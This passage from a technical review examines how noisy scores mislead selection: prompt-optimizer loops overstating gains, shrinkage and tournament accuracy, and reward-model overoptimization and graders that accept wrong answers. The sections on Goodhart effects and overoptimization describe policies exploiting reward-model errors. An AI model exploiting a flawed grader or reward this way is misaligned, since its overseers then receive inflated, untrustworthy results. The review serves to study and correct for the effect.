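| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This narrowing of the gap was statistically significant in every case except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the loop while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

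Better measurement did not always lead to a better system. Scoring on 256 tasks instead of 16 raised the real gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so it is not evidence of a benefit. The GSM8K proposals may have included few real improvements, since none of the first-round rewrites in the earlier loops had improved accuracy there.

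### Reusing the same tasks

The single-round model assumes new tasks, but most loops use the same selection set throughout. The current version's score therefore still includes any luck that helped it get selected when new candidates are compared with it. Suppose the current version has a true score of 70% but scores 80% on the selection set. A new version with a true score of 76% and no luck would score 76% and lose. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The new version is at less of a disadvantage when it is similar to the current one, because a rewrite that leaves most answers unchanged also keeps much of the luck.

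Hu and Tang's data fit this account but do not establish it. With 16 tasks, gains from changes accepted against an already selected version were overstated by 5.2 points, while the model predicts 9.7 for new tasks. In loops with 256 tasks, the share of candidates that beat the current version on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out tasks fell only from 50% to 16%, so greedy acceptance may have rejected real improvements. But nearly all of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, within one standard error of zero. Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism causally, and it remains unclear whether lock-in makes a loop's results meaningfully worse.

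A bar that is too high may help if most proposals are harmful, because it keeps many of them out. In a small test on TREC with 64 tasks, drawing a new selection set every round raised the number of accepted changes over three runs from 16 to 33. The share of accepted changes that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%, and the final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, because the difference in harmful shares was not statistically significant and the runs with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates per round.

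### Stricter acceptance rules

A stricter rule let through fewer bad changes than greedy acceptance and did better for single decisions on new tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. A rule that set its threshold from an earlier pilot run did 0.77 points better than greedy, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of rounds instead of 44%.

This advantage did not appear in complete runs in the pre-registered study. With 16 tasks, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. Another rule, which chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half, ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement from the pilot-based rule, so a large benefit is unlikely.

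A conventional significance test did worse on TREC, finishing 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 below for the larger one. At the 5% level, a change can pass this test only if the new version solves at least five tasks that the old version fails, even if it fails none that the old version solves. With 16 tasks, few changes can pass, and the test rejected large real gains in the early rounds along with the noise. Lock-in may be another reason that stricter rules added so little, since it would already make greedy acceptance less likely to accept changes in later rounds.

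### Reported and real gains of prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested two established tools. GEPA rewrites a prompt after examining failures on training tasks, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a batch of prompts first, then searches among them. Qwen3.5-4B solved the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the prompts. In the table, the reported gain is the rise in the selection score, and the real gain is the rise on the 600 held-out tasks. The last two rows show the simple greedy loop with Qwen3.5-4B writing its own instructions.

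| Method and benchmark | Reported, 16 tasks | Real, 16 tasks | Reported, 256 tasks | Real, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
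| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Greedy loop from a strong prompt, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

With 16 tasks, the reported gain was too high in every row. The problem is worst when the starting prompt is already good, because little real improvement is left and almost all of the reported gain is luck. These figures concern the scores that GEPA uses to choose between versions. They do not cast doubt on its published results, which come from separate test sets.

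A larger selection set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but gave GEPA no detectable benefit. MIPROv2 searched essentially the same prompts in both cases, so the larger set made its choice more accurate, but it required sixteen times as much evaluation. The GEPA comparison fixed the number of scored answers, at 2,250 in the first two rows. That was enough to build a pool of 91 prompts with 16 tasks but only 9 with 256. The extra search with 16 tasks seems to have made up for the noisier choices.

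### Three ways to correct for noise

PACE corrects the decision to accept a change, SIREN corrects the score reported after a search, and the *Phantom Gains* audit corrects the list of problems that a model has learned to solve.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces greedy acceptance with a betting test. The test starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 on each task that only the new version gets right, multiplies it by 0.5 on each task that only the old version gets right, and leaves it unchanged on all other tasks. The loop accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the developer checks the stake, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

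ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts. When the noisy proposals on GSM8K included one large improvement, 30 to 42% of the changes that greedy acceptance kept brought no gain on 120 fresh tasks, while PACE kept only the real improvement. When no large improvement was available and answers were randomly sampled, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE made fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, but Hu and Tang found no such decline in their pre-registered runs. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of tasks accepted about as few bad changes as PACE, so most of the benefit probably comes from requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change.

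PACE's guarantee covers each proposed change separately, so 100 useless proposals can still lead to up to five false acceptances on average. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate is fixed in advance and tested on new tasks, so choosing the best of several candidates first, or reusing the selection set, invalidates it. The test also misses small gains, because the quickest way to reach a stake of 20 is to win eight times in a row, which rarely happens in a set of 16 tasks.

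*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a method that corrects the score a developer reports after the search for improvements, without changing the search itself. It assumes that the search has finished, its shortlist of versions is fixed, and a separate pool of tasks is available. SIREN repeatedly splits this pool in two, uses one part to weight the versions by score, and evaluates the weighted mix on the other. Its error bars account for uncertainty in both the weights and the evaluation. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reporting the highest score on the pool without correction gave results 1.4 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value, while SIREN's average error was below 0.1.

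That comparison favors SIREN, because the reference value is the expected score of SIREN's own weighted mix. With the settings used, a version that scores 10 points higher receives only about a tenth more weight, so the mix is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer who plans to deploy the best version needs the expected score of that version instead. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with what it is meant to estimate, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN.

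The third correction is for training that changes the model's parameters. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems and put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. Researchers often show that a model has learned something new by counting the problems it never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. By that measure, the untrained copy appeared to learn 7 of the 25 competition problems it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. This is a form of selection on noise, since the model may have failed some problems in the first round only by chance.

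Requiring two successes seemed to fix the problem, because all seven problems had been solved exactly once. But over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, this stricter rule still counted 5.8% of such problems as learned. Xu, Yan and colleagues therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and ran a significance test on each problem. The test found no false improvements in the untrained model. Of the 22 problems that the model had almost never solved, training on its own answers improved at most two, while training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11. The method needs many evaluations of the untrained model, and four were too few to be reliable. The study covers one family of models and three short rounds of training, so it does not rule out larger gains from longer self-training.

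### Checking the result on unused tasks

A developer who only wants to know whether a loop worked can score the original and current versions on tasks not used for selection. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection tasks, where the real gain averaged 6.2 points. The loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. Shrinking each accepted gain, using noise estimates from the loop's own records, cut the average bias to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7 points.

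Scoring both versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop used. But that error is nearly as large as the average gain, so the check often cannot show whether a particular run made any progress. Measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused tasks.

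## When does the highest score pick a worse system?

If the top score is inflated but the winner is still the best system available, the evaluator expects too much of it but has picked correctly. Picking a system that is worse than one it beat is a more serious mistake.

When every system's error is independent and comes from the same bell curve, an evaluator who has only the scores can't do better than take the highest one. If the true scores also follow a bell curve, shrinkage moves all the scores towards the average in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. The order stays the same for other distributions of true scores too, because the expected true score never falls as the observed score rises. It rises at a rate equal to the variance left in the true score once the observed score is known, divided by the error variance, and this rate can't be negative. Even so, the highest-scoring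 system may not be the best one, and among many close competitors it usually isn't.

### Systems with different amounts of noise

Suppose one system has a true score of 70% and an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ten others have a true score of 68% and errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest observed score among the ten averages 68 + 1.54 × 5, or about 75.7%, and the better system gets the highest score only about 2% of the time.

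An evaluator who knows how noisy each score is can correct for this by using its reliability ratio to shrink it toward the average. If true scores average 68% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio is 4/5 for the precise score and 4/29 for the noisy ones. An observed 70% then shrinks to 69.6%, while 75.7% shrinks to 69.1%. Picking the highest shrunken score finds the better system about 73% of the time.

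Some systems' scores are often noisier than others'. At a true score of 70%, the standard error is 2 points on 500 tasks but 6.5 points on 50, so a ranking that mixes the two test lengths tends to have systems tested on only 50 tasks at both the top and the bottom.

How severely a program selects also matters. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, studied programs that repeatedly score a population of candidates and copy the high scorers. They proved that, in a very large population, copying candidates in proportion to their scores favours the candidate with the highest average score. Keeping only a top fraction favours the candidate with the highest score at the matching percentile of its own scores. If the program keeps the top 10%, for example, the candidate with the highest 90th percentile takes over, even if another candidate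 has a higher average.

The test case was a dice game in which a player adds up rolls and stops at a chosen target, but loses everything if they roll a 4. The candidate targets were 10, 16 and 22. Keeping the top half of scores led to the cautious 10, while keeping the top tenth led to the risky 22. Copying in proportion to score mostly favoured 16, which has the best average. In the example with true scores of 70% and 68%, the noisier type gains the advantage once the program keeps less than about the top 31%. A competitor that could choose its own variance would then have a reason to raise it.

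Evaluators often don't know which scores are noisy, and a very high score can be a sign of a faulty evaluation. Suppose true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. In nine evaluations out of ten, the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 2 points, but in the tenth a fault raises it to 10. A system that scores 76% then has an expected true score of 72.5%. A system that scores 80% has an expected true score of only 70.8%, because a score that high very likely came from a faulty evaluation, so the system that scored 76% is the better choice.

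### When extreme errors are more common than extreme quality

That example depends on the tails of the two distributions, which are the parts far from the average. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with city sizes or financial losses. A bell curve has a light tail. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is huge, not because both are fairly large.

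Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied selection by noisy scores in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In their model, the observed score is quality plus error, and the selector accepts only answers that score above a threshold. They proved two results about what happens as the threshold rises without limit.

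- If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of quality is lighter by a sufficient margin, the average quality of accepted answers falls back to the average of all answers. Selection ends up choosing on error alone.
- If the tail of the error falls off faster than any exponential curve, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit.

Both results require error to be independent of quality and quality to have a finite average. The first also requires the error distribution to meet a condition slightly stricter than having a heavy tail.

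If quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error larger than *t* falls as 1/*t*³, then answers that score above a high threshold *t* have an average quality of about 3/*t*. That average falls from 0.3 at a threshold of 10 to 0.1 at a threshold of 30. Moderate selection still helps in this case, and the gain disappears only at extreme thresholds.

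Developers often try to prevent such failures by limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure the distance as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give each answer. Kwa and colleagues showed that this limit doesn't help if scores have a heavy tail. A model can give answers scoring above *t* with a probability of about *c*/*t*, which adds roughly *c* to its average score however large *t* is. As *t* grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero. The problem can't arise in this form if scores are bounded, as percentages of tasks passed are.

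The scores here come from reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. These scores have no fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model followed a distribution close to a bell curve. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for unusually high-scoring texts found none that would bring a large gain at a small divergence. The evidence is against heavy tails, but it covers two fairly small reward models, and the search could examine only a tiny part of the possible texts.

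Even light-tailed noise can make selection fail if the noise varies with quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for answers within one standard deviation of the mean have an error with a standard deviation of 2, and scores for all other answers have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet hard selection picks almost entirely from the mediocre group, because only those answers can get a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected answers tends to 0 as selection gets harder. It actually tends to 1, because the best answers in the noisy group need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, hard selection stops finding excellent answers.

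### Selecting against a learned reward model

The best-known measurements of this problem are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true ("gold") scores. They used this model to label the better answer in each of many pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with the smaller models and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

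One method was best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell as selection became stronger, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly, from 5.9 at 1,000 answers to 10.0 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

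Independent noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues call the effect of such noise regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier classification, and their formula for it is the shrinkage formula. Under that formula, the gold score rises whenever the reward model's score does. They think the main cause of the fall is that strong selection finds answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

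The training labels also had no random error, because the answer the gold model preferred was always labeled the winner. The smaller models made mistakes because their data and capacity were limited, and they would repeat those mistakes on the same kind of answer. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of systematic error. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so independent errors should not have caused a decline, and they suspect that answers with large errors also tend to have low quality.

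*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in this rate and may have made it worse.

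The main revision concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*. In their model, the true qualities of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. No method can then gain more than

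σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and carry no information about the rest. Even someone who knew the exact quality of those answers could only pick the best relevant one, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 25%. The formula also suggests setting the divergence limit near log(*pM*), since a much lower limit wastes data and a much higher one brings no further gain and risks a decline.

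Random errors in the comparisons leave the form of this law unchanged. If the comparisons are chosen to match each answer against many others, the errors largely average out. The guaranteed gain is smaller than with perfect labels, but it does not fall when the limit on divergence is looser than the data can support. This supports the view that random noise alone makes further selection useless but not harmful.

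Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than the alternatives they tried, with and without noisy labels. As in the 2022 experiments, the gold standard was another model, so neither study measures the gap between a reward model and what people want.

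### Trying again until a grader accepts

With a pass-or-fail grader, a developer can let a model try repeatedly and use the first answer that passes. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, more attempts can only help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives limit the accuracy this method can reach, however many attempts the model makes.

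Let *q* be the model's chance of solving a given task in one attempt. If the grader accepts all correct answers and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, the first accepted answer is correct with probability *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*). This probability is the ceiling on accuracy because it doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Ceiling if the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers | Ceiling if it accepts 5% | Ceiling if it accepts 5% and also rejects half of correct answers |
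|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that is right 10% of the time can never match the first-try accuracy of one that is right 70% of the time, however many times it retries. The last column shows that this ceiling is even lower when the grader also rejects correct answers. Stroebl and colleagues regard such false negatives as a smaller problem because the model can try again, which is correct for a grader with no false positives.

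Stroebl and colleagues ran their experiments on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the grader and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The researchers speculate that this is because weaker models understand the tasks less well. The arithmetic above would produce much of this pattern even if the tests caught the same share of every model's mistakes.

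More attempts can also make the results worse. Tasks with no accepted answer after many attempts are mostly ones the model can hardly solve, so an answer accepted late is more likely to be a false positive. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, using accepted answers is worthwhile only when more than 80% of them are correct. When Stroebl and colleagues included such harms, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and zero for some weak models, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

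The models and tasks in that study are now old, so its figures don't describe current systems. The ceiling still applies wherever tests accept wrong answers, and OpenAI's engineers found in 2026 that the tests in part of SWE-bench Pro do.

### How often a tournament finds the best player

An evaluator who compares systems through matches also has to choose a format. In *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006) calculated how often the most able player wins under each of three formats. In a contest, everyone performs once and the best performance wins. In a knockout, players meet in pairs and the loser is eliminated. In a round robin, everyone meets everyone else and the player with the most wins comes first. In their model, each performance equals the player's ability plus fresh noise, with the same spread for all players. The model leaves out incentives by assuming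 that players always try their hardest.

The table gives the chance that the best player wins when the noise has the same standard deviation as ability. The Pareto distribution has a heavy upper tail, so a few players are far better than the rest.

| Distribution of ability | Players | Contest | Knockout | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4 | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Bell curve | 8 | 46% | 50% | 55% |
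| Bell curve | 16 | 37% | 42% | 55% |
| Bell curve | 128 | 22% | 30% | 68% |
| Uniform | 128 | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Pareto | 16 | 48% | 54% | 68% |
| Pareto | 128 | 69% | 73% | 85% |

Adding players creates more rivals who might get lucky, but if ability has a long upper tail, it also widens the gap between the best player and the next. For the Pareto distribution, the contest's accuracy falls from 50% with four players to 46% with eight, then climbs to 69% with 128. A uniform distribution has no upper tail, so adding players only puts more of them close to the best player in ability.

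The tournament format matters most when noise and differences in ability are of similar size. If noise is very small, the best player nearly always wins, so the format with the fewest matches is good enough. If noise is very large, every format picks a winner almost at random, so extra matches are not worth playing. In between, the round robin is usually the most accurate, but with 128 players it takes 8,128 matches, compared with 127 for a knockout. Ryvkin and Ortmann weigh accuracy against the costs of running a tournament. With 16 players whose abilities follow a bell curve, a round robin raises the chance of finding the best player by 13 percentage points over a knockout and takes 105 more matches. Even if time costs nothing, the round robin is worthwhile only if a match costs less than about 0.12% of the value of finding the best player.

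When there are very many players, a round robin can become more accurate as noise increases within a certain range. The strongest rivals then take more wins from each other than from the best player. The published version of the study, *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (Ryvkin and Ortmann, 2008), found similar reversals in the winner's expected ability and expected rank.

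Much of the round robin's advantage comes from repetition, since each of the 128 players performs 127 times. If the evaluator scored every performance and averaged each player's scores, the best player would come first more than 80% of the time, compared with 68% when only wins count. Developers who can score systems directly therefore lose information if they reduce the results to wins and losses.

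Some systems, such as game-playing agents, can only be tested against each other. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei et al., 2019) gives a formula for how many matches are enough to rank such agents. The number grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap between two agents' average results against the same opponent. For ten agents in a two-player game with results between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees a correct ranking with 90% confidence after about 6,600 matches per pairing if the smallest gap is 0.1, and after about 26,500 if it is 0.05. These are worst-case guarantees. In simulations based on soccer and poker agents, about 1,000 matches per pairing gave reasonably accurate rankings under a less demanding version of the ranking method.

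Rowland and colleagues also tried choosing matches as the results came in. They dropped a comparison once the error bars of the two averages no longer overlapped. In the soccer example, some versions of this method spent most of their 100,000 games on a few nearly equal pairings and left many others unresolved. Accepting a higher risk of error on each comparison reduced the total number of errors, because it left games for the other comparisons. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) improved on this method in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* by always playing the match expected to give the most information about the final ranking.

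## What do random grading errors do to a system in training?

Reinforcement learning uses many thousands of scores, and each one changes the system only slightly, so random grading errors have many chances to cancel out. They have fewer chances when an evaluator chooses between finished systems, because the evaluator uses each score only once or a few times. Whether errors cancel out during training depends on how often the grader is wrong and whether it repeats the same errors.

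### One training step

Most research on this question uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method in which a model answers each task several times and the answers are compared.

1. The model writes several answers to the same task, typically 8 or 16.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
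4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A larger advantage causes a larger adjustment.

If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer one of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that step.

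GRPO usually also includes clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. Some developers add a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point.

### Why J sets the direction of learning

Youden's J is the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the grader accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

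Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that J determines whether GRPO improves a model. Suppose the grader accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. In a large group with average reward *m* and standard deviation σ, a correct answer has an average advantage of (*a* − *m*)/σ and a wrong answer one of (*b* − *m*)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

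advantage gap = (*a* − *b*)/σ = J/σ.

For pass-or-fail rewards, σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of all answers that the grader accepts.

If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. When half the model's answers are wrong, this grader accepts 45% of all answers, so σ is 0.497 and the gap, J/σ, is about 1.41. Without grading errors, J would be 1, σ would be 0.5 and the gap would be 2. The errors therefore weaken the push towards correct answers by about 30% but don't change its direction.

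In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers *w* changes at a rate of

−η × (J/σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the size of the training steps. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers keeps shrinking towards zero, however small J is. If J is zero, there is no average movement in either direction. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", because grading errors slow learning down without changing where it ends.

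How much the errors slow learning depends on how often the model already solves the task. The table shows the advantage gap, calculated from the formula, as a percentage of the gap under error-free grading.

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Grader accepts 10% of wrong answers | Grader rejects 10% of correct answers | Grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones |
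|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 95% | 45% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 56% | 36% |

False positives do the most damage on tasks the model rarely solves, where most of the accepted answers may be wrong. False negatives are most harmful on tasks it nearly always solves, where most of the rejected answers may be correct, and they also make the last stage of training much slower. Without false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the inverse square of the number of steps, so cutting it to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps, compared with about a hundred times as many when there are false negatives.

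### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that the grader's error rates are the same for every kind of wrong answer and every kind of correct answer. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers overall might accept one kind every time, and training would then favour that kind over correct answers even though J is positive.

The derivation also assumes large groups and small training steps. In a group of eight, the average and standard deviation vary by chance, which makes individual updates less accurate even with a perfect grader. The model must also solve the task occasionally, because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model has written.

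A KL penalty also changes the conclusion, because grading errors then affect where training ends. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. Errors weaken that push, so the final accuracy is lower. Suppose a model solves a task half the time before training, and error-free grading would raise this to 82% with the penalty in place. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the grader with a J of 0.7 would raise it only to about 75%.

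### A test on programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python programming tasks. They graded its programs with unit tests, then randomly reversed some of the results. The model wrote eight answers per task, and they trained it without a KL penalty, running each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation tasks on its first attempt.

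| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative, as predicted. Runs with noisy rewards were still less accurate than clean runs when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on whether they would reach the same accuracy with much longer training.

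At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The table of advantage gaps suggests that this was because the model started out solving few of the tasks, which is when false positives slow learning most. At 12.8% correct, the gap is 23% of its full size with 70% false positives and 52% with 70% false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result with the different speeds late in training. That explanation fits less well, because those speeds favour a grader without false negatives, and that grader did worse here.

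The collapse at −0.1 was much faster than the formula implies. The run with 70% false positives gained only 1.8 points, and at the start of training, the push towards wrong answers in the −0.1 run should have been less than a third as strong as that run's push towards correct ones. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and gave a reward of zero. This would have added false negatives and made J more negative than intended.

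The researchers generated the errors as the theory assumes, at random and at the same rate for all wrong answers. The results therefore support the mathematics, but they don't show that real graders make errors of this kind.

### How much random noise a model can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied what happens when errors are shared between answers. They trained models on 374 short programming tasks from MBPP. Each task has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. With 16 answers to a task, the results form a grid of 16 rows and three columns, which the researchers corrupted in four ways:

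- flipping each test result separately,
- flipping all three results for an answer,
- flipping the results of one test for all 16 answers,
- flipping the whole grid.

They drew new flips each time a task came up, so a task with reversed rewards in one pass would probably have correct ones in the next.

The main experiment trained Qwen3 8B with whole grids flipped. The model scored 0.487 before training. The table gives its average score on 90 validation tasks, measured with unflipped tests at the same two late checkpoints in every run.

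| Grids flipped | Runs | Average score | Difference from clean training (points) | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The model lost little up to 20% noise and clearly did worse at 40%. This fits Rad and colleagues' account, in which flipping a fraction *p* of grids multiplies the average push towards better answers by 1 − 2*p*. The push falls to 60% of its normal strength at 20% noise, and to 20% of it at 40% noise. A weaker push may be enough if training runs long enough, and some noisy runs were still improving after the last of these checkpoints.

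At 50%, the rewards carry no information about which answers are better. Late scores averaged 0.355, lower than before training, and varied widely between the four runs. But the runs' best scores during training averaged 0.599, higher than before training. One reason may be that the researchers left uncorrupted the −0.25 penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn to present its answers correctly. The experiment therefore can't fully separate learning to program from learning the required format.

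Noise also affected single attempts more than repeated ones. In the two runs at 40% noise with this measurement, the best rate of fully correct programs on one attempt was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% after clean training. With 16 attempts per task, both rates were 89.4%.

### Why shared errors did less harm

In the comparison of the four patterns, errors shared by the whole group did less damage than errors in individual answers. The table gives each run's best score at 10% noise, averaged over runs.

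| What is flipped | Qwen3 8B | Runs | GLM4 9B | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 4 | 0.905 | 3 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 6 | 0.900 | 3 |
| One test, for all answers | 0.893 | 2 | 0.891 | 1 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.864 | 2 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 |

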